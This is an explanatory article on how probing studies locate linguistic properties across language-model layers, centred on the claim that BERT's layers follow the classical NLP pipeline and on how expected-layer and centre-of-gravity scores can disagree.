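# Processing stages across the layers of language models: the BERT pipeline claim and the stage accounts of decoder models

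## Encoder models, decoder models and the two claims about their layers

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words of a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017 and passes the text through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The layers share one design, but each has its own learned weights. The design doesn't assign a different function to each layer, so any difference in function between early and late layers has to come from training. Researchers have proposed two well-known descriptions of such differences. One uses terms from linguistics to describe BERT, a model that Google published in 2018, and the other describes the kind of model behind today's chatbots in terms of predicting the next word.

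### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training. BERT's has 30,000 entries and GPT-2's has 50,257. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama 3.1 70B needs four tokens for "Colosseum". An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT and 1,600 in the largest GPT-2.

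From then on every token position carries one running vector, and each layer adds something to it. For current models Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps inside layer $l$ in a form equivalent to this:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

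The vector that enters the layer is $h_l$, and Norm rescales it to a standard size. Attention consists of several heads and is the only component that moves information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it may draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has numbers. Each neuron computes one activation from the incoming vector, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that activation, and adds the result to the total.

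The running vector has a name, the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. At any depth it is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{k<l} (a_k + m_k)$$

Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so a property that a researcher finds in the stream at layer 10 may have entered at layer 2. A researcher can also leave out one layer's contribution, and the next layer still receives a vector of the right shape. BERT's layers also read from and add to a shared vector, but BERT normalizes after each addition, which makes the vector a repeatedly rescaled sum. Newer models instead normalize the input to each component.

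After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last normalized vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

### Both sides of the blank, or only the left

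What a model's layers learn depends on its training task. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained their model to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, replaced 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, left the other 10% unchanged, and scored the model on recovering the originals. They did not mask every chosen token because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. In every layer, each position can attend to the whole passage, both left and right. The model came in two main sizes, BERT-base with 12 layers and 110 million parameters and BERT-large with 24 layers and 340 million.

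GPT models and their successors learn to predict the next token. The probability of a whole text factors into a product of such predictions:

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A causal mask in the attention step keeps each position from using later positions, so the model must predict the next token without access to it. The model makes a prediction at every position, including those in the middle of a prompt. To generate text, it appends a predicted token to the input and runs again.

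The two designs are called encoders and decoders. The original transformer was a translation system with one stack of layers to process the source sentence and another to produce the translation. BERT resembles the first stack, and GPT resembles the second. Devlin and colleagues note that the version that uses only left context is called a "decoder" because it can generate text.

In the sentence "The bank was muddy," BERT's attention can add information from "muddy" to the vector for "bank" from the first layer onwards. A decoder can't do this at any layer, because "muddy" comes after "bank". If a decoder determines which kind of bank is meant, it does so at the position of "muddy" or later. The two models are also trained to predict different words from the vector at "bank". By the last layer, a decoder's vector has to predict the next word, "was". BERT's has to predict at most "bank" itself,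 and training scores that prediction only when the token is among the 15% chosen for prediction.

### The classical pipeline

Before neural networks dominated the field, much software for natural language processing (NLP) worked as a chain of separate programs, each of which added one kind of annotation and passed the result to the next. The Stanford CoreNLP toolkit of 2014 is a familiar example. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses an example sentence that can illustrate the whole sequence: "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand".

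| Step | What it labels | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | the grammatical class of each word | "brand" is a noun |
| Parsing, by constituents | the type of each phrase | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
| Parsing, by dependencies | the grammatical link between two words | "global" modifies "brand" |
| Entity recognition | the kind of thing a name refers to | "Disney" is an organization |
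| Semantic roles | who or what plays which part in an event or state | "The important thing about Disney" is an argument of the first "is" |
| Coreference | whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney" and "it" do |

Labeling the semantic roles in "Mary pushed John" means identifying Mary as the one who pushes and John as the one who gets pushed.

The steps run in this order because later ones use the results of earlier ones. Tagging and parsing come first because a program that assigns roles needs the verb and the boundaries of the phrases around it. A program that looks for the antecedent of "it" does better if an earlier step has labeled Disney as an organization and not a person. The drawback of a strict chain is that each step passes on only one answer. If the tagger labels "brand" as a verb, the parser has to build a tree around the mistake.

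How classical this pipeline was is disputed. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) calls the idea a "rather naïve view" of the field's history. The earliest work on machine translation did discuss separate stages for words, syntax and meaning, but its pioneers held that each stage should pass on as much ambiguity as possible, for both efficiency and accuracy. By the paper's account, the pipeline view proper arrived only in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It grew out of NLP's heavy reliance on classical logic and out of psychological research that pointed to separate modules in human sentence processing, such as Jerry Fodor's 1983 work. Its defenders soon softened it into a convenient abstraction and described the processing as incremental or flexible. The classical pipeline is therefore best taken as a reference order for comparing layers, since it was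 never a settled doctrine about how language must be processed. A model that keeps an ambiguity open for many layers would be doing roughly what the translation pioneers recommended.

### Entropy, divergence and three operations on a layer

Two quantities recur in the evidence for both claims. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, and one certain token gives 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a reference distribution $p$:

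$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If $p$ gives two tokens 50% each and $q$ gives them 75% and 25%, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result (to 0.19 bits in this case), so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of a distribution from a uniform one over $N$ items is $\log_2 N$ minus the distribution's entropy. Work on BERT applies the measure to weights spread over layers, to see whether a property is concentrated at a few depths, whereas work on decoders mostly applies it to predictions over the vocabulary.

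Such predictions normally exist only at the top of the stack. The logit lens obtains provisional ones further down by applying the last normalization and the unembedding to an intermediate layer. In the notation of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_l]\, W_U$$

The formula follows from the fact that each layer adds to the stream. The model's actual output is $\text{LayerNorm}[h_l + \text{everything the remaining layers add}]\,W_U$, and the lens sets the second term in the brackets to zero. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, and the layer-20 vector at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

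The logit lens is imprecise, and it suits models that normalize before each component, which BERT does not do. On GPT-2, its predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. On two other decoders, BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also found that the lens was systematically biased towards some vocabulary items. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average distribution over tokens diverged from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. Their remedy, the tuned lens, fits a linear map and an offset for each layer to convert its vectors into the form that the unembedding takes as input.

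A lens only reads the stream, so researchers have to change something and watch the output to learn whether the model uses what is there. Layer deletion skips one layer, so the stream passes it unchanged ($h_{l+1} = h_l$). Papers also call this zero ablation or layer skipping. Reading a layer through the logit lens amounts to deleting all the remaining layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting chosen activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input.

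Deleting a layer disturbs a model more than patching activations does. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Deleting a layer removes everything it contributes, including anything it does to detect that the text is English or states a fact about a place. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" keeps those properties constant and changes only the landmark. If the score for "Paris" then rises relative to "Rome", the patched activations carried information about which landmark was named.

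### The two claims

The pipeline claim comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They reported that BERT represents the steps of the classical pipeline in distinct regions and in the expected order: part-of-speech tagging, parsing, entity recognition, semantic roles, coreference. Their evidence came from probes, small classifiers that predict a linguistic label from the activations of a frozen model. They found the same general order in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. The order holds on average over many sentences, but they reported that BERT often departs from it on single sentences, and they described the work as exploratory.

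The stage claim comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), in which Lad, Lee and colleagues studied 16 decoders from five model families, with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. They proposed four stages. The first layers join pieces of words and names into single representations (detokenization), and the next layers construct abstract properties of the context (feature engineering). From around the middle, layers convert those features into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling). The last layers give the next-token distribution its final form (residual sharpening). Lad and colleagues present this as a hypothesis with approximate boundaries, and they allow that several stages may run within a single layer.

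The pipeline claim divides layers by linguistic level, while the stage claim divides them by function in next-token prediction. Whether "it" refers to Disney is a fact about the sentence, regardless of any model, but output sharpening can only occur in a system with an output distribution. The two lists therefore do not match. The classical pipeline has no counterpart to detokenization, because it starts from whole words, or to forming a prediction, because it ends in an analysis of the sentence. All of its steps might fit inside the first two stages of a decoder, or they might stretch across all four. Different findings would also count against each claim. If information about coreference reliably appeared in lower layers of BERT than information about parts of speech, that would count against the pipeline claim but not the stage claim. A decoder that predicted just as well without its first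 layers would be a problem only for the stage claim.

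## How probing studies score the depth of a linguistic property

To show that BERT represents parts of speech in earlier layers than coreference, a researcher needs a depth score for each. For their pipeline claim, Tenney and colleagues condensed the probe results from all of BERT's layers into one average layer per task. Different reasonable ways of taking that average can put the same two tasks in opposite orders.

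### Edge probing

The probes use a format that Tenney and colleagues introduced in *What do you learn from context?* The format treats every annotation as a labeled link, or edge, attached to one or two spans, which are runs of neighbouring tokens in a sentence. Part-of-speech tags, phrase types and entity types need one span, while dependencies, semantic roles and coreference need two. In their semantic role example, the first span is the verb "eat", the second is "strawberry ice cream", and the correct label marks the second as the thing eaten.

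The procedure first runs the sentence through the encoder with its weights frozen. If training the probe could also change those weights, it would alter the encoder's vectors to suit the probe, and the result would no longer describe the original model. Annotated corpora mostly mark spans of whole words, but the model may split a word such as "pineapples" into two tokens, "pinea" and "pples", so an alignment program finds the tokens that cover each annotated word.

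The probe then receives the vectors inside the spans and nothing else. It projects each vector down to 256 numbers, with separate projections for the first and second span, since it may need different information from a verb than from the verb's argument. Spans differ in length, so the probe pools each one into a single vector:

$$r = \sum_{i \in \text{span}} a_i e_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(w \cdot e_i)}{\sum_{j \in \text{span}} \exp(w \cdot e_j)}$$

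Here $e_i$ is the projected vector of token $i$, and $w$ is a set of weights that the probe learns. This attention step is part of the probe and is separate from BERT's attention heads.

A two-layer MLP takes the pooled vectors, joined end to end, and outputs a separate probability for each label, so one pair of spans can receive several labels. Semantic proto-roles, one of the eight tasks, require this. In "It endorsed the White House strategy," for example, the endorser both was aware of the event and still existed after it. Training adjusts only the probe.

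The last step is to score the probe on text it was not trained on. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the probe finds. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

A probe that assigns 80 labels correctly, adds 10 wrong ones and misses 30 has an F1 score of (2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 10 + 30) = 160/200, or 80%. Tenney and colleagues add up these counts over all labels before computing F1 (micro-averaging), so frequent labels dominate a task's score.

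The format is useful because it restricts the probe to spans. A probe that receives only the vectors for "Disney" and "it" has no access to the words around them, so any information about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the encoder. The format also makes the tasks easier than they are in practice, because the annotation supplies the correct spans, whereas a working parser has to find them. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of complete systems. For coreference, the corpus marks only pairs that refer to the same thing, so the researchers used all other pairs of marked expressions as negative examples.

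Two features of the set-up affect any comparison between tasks. The amount of training data ranges from 2.1 million labeled words for part-of-speech tagging to 7,600 labeled pairs in one of the proto-role datasets, so some depth estimates should be much noisier than others. On many tasks, a probe can also achieve a large part of its score without context. With only BERT-large's token embeddings, a probe reaches an F1 of 88.1 on parts of speech and 75.7 on coreference, compared with 96.9 and 91.4 when it has access to all the layers.

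Other studies build the probe's input differently. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) averages the vectors of all tokens in the input and fits a simple linear classifier to the average. *Where meaning lives* (2026) points out that most work uses a single method of extracting vectors, and that a property's apparent location might depend on that method. It therefore compares three extraction methods on 58 psycholinguistic features in 10 models.

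### The best single layer

The simplest depth score trains a separate probe on each layer and picks the layer with the highest result:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell S(\ell)$$

$S(\ell)$ is the test score, on unseen text, of a probe that receives only layer $\ell$. Layer 0 is the token embeddings, and each later layer $\ell$ is the output of the $\ell$-th transformer block. The score is easy to understand, but the curve of scores is often almost flat near its peak, so chance can determine which layer scores highest. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), the best layer for part-of-speech tagging changed with the probe's random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%.

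Niu and colleagues show that when accuracy varies little across layers, the layer assigned to a task can depend on the rule used to choose it. They took published single-layer results on BERT for ten tasks and applied two rules. The first gave each task its top-scoring layer, which several tasks could share. The second gave each task a different layer, chosen to maximize the product of all the accuracies. Recognizing the tense of a sentence was assigned to layer 9 under the first rule and layer 5 under the second. The accuracies for tense at layers 6 and 11 differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

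The best layer, where a probe extracts the property most accurately, may be well above the layer where the property entered the residual stream. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that the pipeline comparison calls for the entry point. In a chain of programs, the tagger's place is where it adds the tags, even if later programs keep using them. They therefore look for the layer with the largest gain in score over the previous layer, $S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)$.

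Scoring depth by the best single layer or by the largest gain can change the order of real tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained part-of-speech probes on seven BERT models, each for a different language, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They scored words that carried their most frequent tag separately from words that carried a less usual one, such as a word that is normally a verb but serves as a noun. By best single layer, the unusual tags come later, as one would expect, at an average of layer 6.1 against 3.6 for the usual ones. By largest gain, they come earlier, at layer 1.3 against 2.3. The same curves produce both results because the unusual tags start from a much lower score, which rises steeply in the first layers that bring in context, and then small improvements over several more layers move the peak higher up. The individual models vary a good deal, though. For the most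 frequent tags, the best layer ranges from 2 in the Turkish model to 6 in the German one.

### Mixing weights and the centre of gravity

A probe on one layer can also miss information that is spread over several. Scalar mixing deals with this by giving the probe a weighted sum of all the layers, with one weight per layer that the probe learns along with everything else. For token $i$ and task $\tau$:

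$$h_{i,\tau} = \gamma_\tau \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weights $s_\tau^{(\ell)}$ come out of a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1, and $\gamma_\tau$ sets the overall size. Tenney and colleagues interpret a high weight as evidence that a layer holds more information about the task. They summarize the weights by the centre of gravity, the average layer number when each layer counts in proportion to its weight:

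$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\tau^{(\ell)}$$

This score depends on the training data alone. The weights are parameters of the probe, and de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) note in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* that they may not reflect how important a layer is for unseen text. The weights don't seem to be just noise, though. When de Vries and colleagues trained mixing probes on a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, the weights, plotted in layer order, mostly formed smooth curves. Noise would have produced jagged curves, because nothing in the probe's design encodes which layers are neighbours. The curves for tagging and parsing also looked much the same on two Dutch datasets from different genres.

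However, the size of a mixing weight also depends on the length of the vectors it multiplies. If one layer's vectors are ten times shorter than the others, the probe needs a weight ten times larger to give that layer the same influence. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in XLNet, a relative of BERT with a different training task. An earlier study had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its input embeddings for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues found that these embeddings are far shorter than the vectors of XLNet's other layers, which could by itself explain the large weight. BERT's vectors stay about the same length across layers, so the distortion should be much smaller, though they caution that even minor differences might affect conclusions. Normalizing every layer's vectors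 before mixing them reduces the problem.

The probe learns one set of layer weights per task and applies it to every sentence, so, as Niu and colleagues object, the weights cannot capture differences between sentences. For tasks with two spans, the probe uses the same weights for both, although *A Matter of Framing* (2020) suggests that the two words of a pair may draw on different layers in a linguistically meaningful way. The same study points out that the weights suggest an order of tasks but do not directly measure how similarly two tasks use the layers, so it compares tasks by treating each task's weights as a probability distribution over the layers.

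### Cumulative probes and the expected layer

Mixing weights describe which layers a probe uses when it has access to all of them. They leave open how many layers the encoder needs before the right answer becomes available. To estimate this, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes for each task. The first receives only layer 0, the next mixes layers 0 and 1, the one after that mixes layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the full model. The differential score of a layer is the improvement when the probe gains access to it:

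$$\Delta_\tau^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P_\tau^{(\ell-1)})$$

$P_\tau^{(\ell)}$ is the probe with access to layers 0 to $\ell$. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{1\cdot\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + 2\cdot\Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + L\cdot\Delta_\tau^{(L)}}{\Delta_\tau^{(1)} + \Delta_\tau^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta_\tau^{(L)}}$$

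Unlike the centre of gravity, this score is computed entirely from data that the probes were not trained on. Tenney and colleagues describe it as approximately the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly, provided that some layer above the embeddings resolves the example. They call it a pseudo-expectation because F1 is a ratio of counts, not an average over examples. Even if accuracy replaced F1, the description would hold only if no example went from right to wrong between layers, because the gain at each layer is the number of new successes minus the number of new failures.

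In principle, the gain from adding a layer should never be negative, because the probe can give the new layer a weight close to zero and should then do about as well as before. In practice, the score sometimes drops. Tenney and colleagues and de Vries and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the probe learns patterns from the new layer that improve its predictions on the training data but worsen them on other data. Niu and colleagues conclude that if a score can fall while the available information grows, it measures the probe's ability to generalize as well as the content of the layers, and that the two are hard to separate.

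Comparing cumulative probes with single-layer probes can reveal layers that add new information to the vector while making older information harder to extract. De Vries and colleagues found such layers, where the single-layer score fell while the cumulative score rose. Kunz and Kuhlmann also measure gains, but they look back only one layer. They join each layer's vector to the previous layer's, probe the result, and subtract the previous layer's score. They point out that residual connections can carry information past a layer, which limits any score built from gains. If a probe could no longer extract a property at one layer but could again several layers later, a one-step comparison would count the property as new information. A cumulative probe is less prone to this error because it still has access to the layer where the property first appeared.

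The expected layer gives credit only to the first layers that make an answer available. This is a drawback because many examples can be guessed from shallow cues, such as a nearby function word. If layer 1 supplies the cue and layer 12 a full analysis that gives the same label, all the credit goes to layer 1. The mixing weight may still be higher for layer 12, where the property could be easier to extract. This is one reason the expected layer and the mixing weights can indicate very different layers. In BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues found the largest gains for many tasks in layers 1 to 7 and the largest mixing weights in layers 9 to 20.

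The formula works with any score that rises as the probe does better. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies it to parts of a parse tree. Its probe learns a linear map under which the distance between two word vectors approximates the number of links between the words in the tree. The score is the share of links that the probe recovers, so the study can compute separate expected layers for links within a subject phrase and links between the main verb and its dependents. The study repeated the training with five random seeds and reported the spread, which the original BERT work did not do for its averages.

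### How localized a task is

An average says nothing about spread. A centre of gravity of 12 can mean that the probe uses only layer 12, that it uses all the layers of a 24-layer model equally, or that it divides its weight between the bottom and the top. De Vries and colleagues make the related point that the centre coincides with the peak of the weights only if their distribution is roughly normal. To measure concentration, Tenney and colleagues computed the KL divergence of the weights from a uniform distribution:

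$$K(s_\tau) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\tau^{(\ell)} \log_2\left[(L+1)\, s_\tau^{(\ell)}\right]$$

The value ranges from 0 when all layers have equal weight to $\log_2(L+1)$ when one layer has all the weight. For BERT-large, which has 24 layers plus the embeddings, the maximum is about 4.6 bits. The same calculation works for the differential scores once they are divided by their sum, as long as none is negative, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

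The divergence does not depend on which layers hold the weight. Half the weight on layer 1 and half on layer 20 gives the same value as an even split between layers 10 and 11. A high value therefore does not establish that a task occupies one region of the model, and checking this requires plotting all the weights. A value near 0 is easier to interpret, because it means the weight is spread almost evenly across the layers. The average layer then falls near the middle largely regardless of the task.

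### An invented example with four layers

The following numbers are invented. They describe two tasks, A and B, in a model with four layers above its embeddings.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cumulative F1 | 80 | 92 | 95 | 96 | 96 |
| A: gain | – | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A: mixing weight | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| B: cumulative F1 | 60 | 66 | 72 | 80 | 84 |
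| B: gain | – | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| B: mixing weight | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The expected layers are:

$$A: \frac{1\cdot12 + 2\cdot3 + 3\cdot1 + 4\cdot0}{12+3+1+0} = \frac{21}{16} \approx 1.31$$

$$B: \frac{1\cdot6 + 2\cdot6 + 3\cdot8 + 4\cdot4}{6+6+8+4} = \frac{58}{24} \approx 2.42$$

The centres of gravity are:

$$A: 0.10 + 0.80 + 1.05 + 0.40 = 2.35$$

$$B: 0.20 \cdot (0+1+2+3+4) = 2.00$$

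By expected layer, task A comes before task B. By centre of gravity it comes after.

Both results are correct, but B's centre of 2.00 doesn't show where the model represents B. Uniform weights always give the middle layer, whatever the task, which would be layer 6 in BERT-base and layer 12 in BERT-large. B's weights are uniform, with a divergence from uniform of 0, compared with about 0.38 bits for A's. The expected layer also moves towards the middle when the gains are even. Four equal gains would give 2.5, and B's gains are nearly equal (0.04 bits from uniform, against 0.99 for A), so its expected layer of 2.42 mostly reflects their evenness.

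Now suppose that B's probe overfits when the fourth layer is added, and its score drops from 80 to 78. The gain at layer 4 becomes −2, and the expected layer is 34/18, or about 1.89. It would have been 42/20, or 2.10, if layer 4 had added nothing. Overfitting at the top of the model thus makes a task look shallower. Larger drops can push the result outside the model's range. If the score fell to 62, the formula would return −15. Kunz and Kuhlmann avoid this in their own measure by setting negative gains to zero before they compute each layer's share. That keeps the average within the model's range, but it counts upward noise and ignores downward noise. If a score fluctuates between 95 and 96 over the upper layers, each rise counts as a gain and no fall counts as a loss.

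The expected layer also leaves out layer 0. Task A reaches 80 of its 96 points there, before the model uses any context, so its expected layer of 1.31 describes only the remaining 16. If the average included the points from layer 0, the expected layer would be 21/96, or 0.22, for A and 58/84, or 0.69, for B. Tenney and colleagues excluded layer 0 to focus on what the contextual layers do, a sensible choice for their question. But it means that the score for part-of-speech tagging in BERT-large is based on fewer than 9 points of F1, and that a low expected layer does not measure how much of a task needs context.

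Later studies put other quantities into the same kind of average, and some of these bring the result much closer to the middle layer. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* weights each layer number by the accuracy of a single-layer probe, then divides by the model's depth so that models of different sizes share a scale from 0 to 1. Fayyaz and colleagues do the same with a compression score, which also reflects how hard the labels are to learn from the vectors. Both quantities stay well above zero even in a poor layer, so every layer keeps substantial weight in the average. If single-layer probes gave A and B the same scores as in the table's F1 rows, their accuracy-weighted centres would be 2.08 and 2.17, nearly equal to each other and to the middle. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) averages the layer numbers of the 96 attention heads, out of GPT-2's 144, that matter most for a task.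 Since each of the 12 layers has 12 heads, the result must lie between 4.5 and 8.5. The study calls this average both the centre of gravity and the expected layer, so the name alone does not identify the formula.

All of these averages treat layer numbers as distances. Niu and colleagues call this a "statistical fallacy", because layer numbers are ordinal. They give the order of the layers but not the amount of processing between them. Niu and colleagues describe the expected layer as more of a "layer torque", because a gain counts for more at a higher layer, just as a weight on a lever has more effect farther from the pivot. In task B, the 4 points gained at layer 4 add 16 to the numerator, while the 6 points gained at layer 2 add only 12.

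Averaging layer numbers is well defined if the score is meant only as a count of transformer blocks, since a block is a definite unit. The spacing between layers matters when someone treats the difference between expected layers of 1.31 and 2.42 as an amount of processing, or when the order of two tasks depends on it. The order can be checked for any pair of tasks. Task A has made 75% of its total gain by layer 1, 94% by layer 2 and all of it by layer 3, while task B has made 25%, 50% and 83%. A is ahead at each of these depths, so its expected layer would be lower than B's under any spacing that kept the layers in order. The order of their centres of gravity, which are calculated from the mixing weights, does depend on the spacing. A has accumulated less of its weight than B up to layer 2 (55% against 60%) but more up to layer 3 (90% against 80%). If layer 4 counted as position 8 instead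 of 4, the centres of gravity would be 2.75 for A and 2.80 for B, and B would be the deeper task on both scores.

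## The finding that BERT's layers follow the classical pipeline

Tenney and colleagues computed both averages for BERT-large, which has 24 layers, on eight tasks. Six of the tasks belong to the classical pipeline, counting constituent and dependency parsing separately. The other two, labeling semantic proto-roles and classifying the relation between two nouns (such as cause and effect), have no fixed place in it.

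| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Entity recognition | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Dependencies | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Relations | 9.40 | 12.83 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 9.93 | 12.72 |

The expected layers follow the textbook order, except that entity recognition comes before dependency parsing. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists parsing first. The centres of gravity support only part of this order. Part-of-speech tagging is lowest and coreference is highest, but the other four pipeline tasks are within 0.7 of a layer of each other. Relations and proto-roles, both semantic tasks, are below constituents, but these two averages are weak evidence about depth because the mixing weights for both tasks are nearly uniform.

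Tenney and colleagues also found that syntactic tasks are more localized than semantic ones. The mixing weights and gains for syntax concentrate on a few layers, while the probes for relations and proto-roles keep improving through nearly all the layers. Entity recognition falls in between. Layer 1 is enough for many examples, but small gains continue far up the model, perhaps from fine distinctions, such as between a place and an organization. The researchers left open whether BERT represents semantic properties poorly or these properties are harder to localize in any model. The idea of distinct regions in a fixed sequence fits the syntactic tasks better than the semantic ones.

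The two columns differ by several layers on every task because most gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the largest mixing weights are in layers 9 to 20. Where the weights are highly concentrated, they peak at or just below the last layers that still improve the score. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow shortcuts and suggest that difficult examples may need much higher layers. If so, the expected layer partly measures how many easy examples a dataset contains, and an expected layer of 4.64 for entities is compatible with hard cases that need layer 15.

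The researchers describe a "stretching" effect between the 12-layer BERT-base and BERT-large, in which the information for a task tends to concentrate at the same depth relative to the top of each model. This suggests that training spreads similar work over however many layers there are. If a task needed a fixed number of processing steps, we would expect its information to peak at about the same layer number in both models.

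### Two sentences that depart from the order

Averages over a dataset can hide what happens in a single sentence. One of the corpora, OntoNotes, has labels for five of the tasks on the same sentences, so Tenney and colleagues could track the cumulative probes' predictions for each sentence from layer to layer. Most cases were uninteresting. The probe already got 89% of the part-of-speech tags right at layer 0, before BERT uses any context, so the researchers used a heuristic to find ambiguous sentences.

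One example sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat badly" and "toronto" is a sports team. Probes on the earliest layers label "toronto" as a place. According to the layer numbers on Tenney and colleagues' conference poster, by layer 2 or 3 the semantic role probe identifies "toronto" as the thing smoked, and the entity label changes from place to organization over layers 3 to 7. The classical pipeline recognizes entities before it labels roles, so it would have passed "place" to the role labeler, and no later step could have corrected it.

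The other sentence begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview that was critical", where China Today is a television network. In the early layers, the probes label "today" as a common noun, a date and a modifier of time. The tag changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes to organization in layers 4 to 5. In layers 6 to 9, the role probe starts to label "china today" as the agent, the one who does the blacking out. These corrections follow the pipeline order, but the probes for all three tasks already gave wrong answers before the first correction, whereas a strict pipeline would not start on entities until tagging was finished.

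Both sentences are therefore evidence against a strict pipeline, in which each step finishes before the next begins and its output stays fixed. They are weaker evidence for the poster's explanation that BERT revises low-level decisions "based on high-level information", because the traces show only when the labels change. In the first sentence, "playoffs" and "hits" could support both the role and the entity type without either depending on the other. Each depth also has its own separately trained probe, so a change of label means that the probe with one more layer gives a different answer. BERT itself may never have settled on "place".

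It's also unclear how common such cases are. According to the published abstract, BERT "can and often does" adjust the pipeline, but according to another version, it "occasionally inverts the order". Neither version gives a count, and a search for ambiguous sentences can't produce one.

### Similar results in other models and tasks

A year before the BERT study, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) found a similar order in three older kinds of model in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*. They compared a 4-layer LSTM (a recurrent network, which processes text word by word), a 6-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Each model had two networks, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. Linear probes tagged parts of speech best from the LSTM's bottom layer, the transformer's second and the convolutional network's third. In every model, the best layer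 for labeling phrases was either the same layer or a higher one.

Peters and colleagues tested pronouns without training a probe. They subtracted the average vector of the surrounding phrase from the pronoun's vector and picked the most similar earlier noun that matched the pronoun in number. At the best layers, near the top of each model, this found the right noun in 52% to 57% of cases. Always picking the first noun that matched in number was right in 47% of cases.

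They explain the order by the different amounts of context the tasks need. A tag depends mostly on nearby words, a phrase on a wider stretch, and a pronoun's antecedent can be further away still. These differences would produce the same order even if no task used the results of another. Not every semantic task drew on the upper layers. When Peters and colleagues trained systems on a mixture of all layers, the transformer's weights for judging whether one sentence follows from another went largely to the word embeddings and the first layer.

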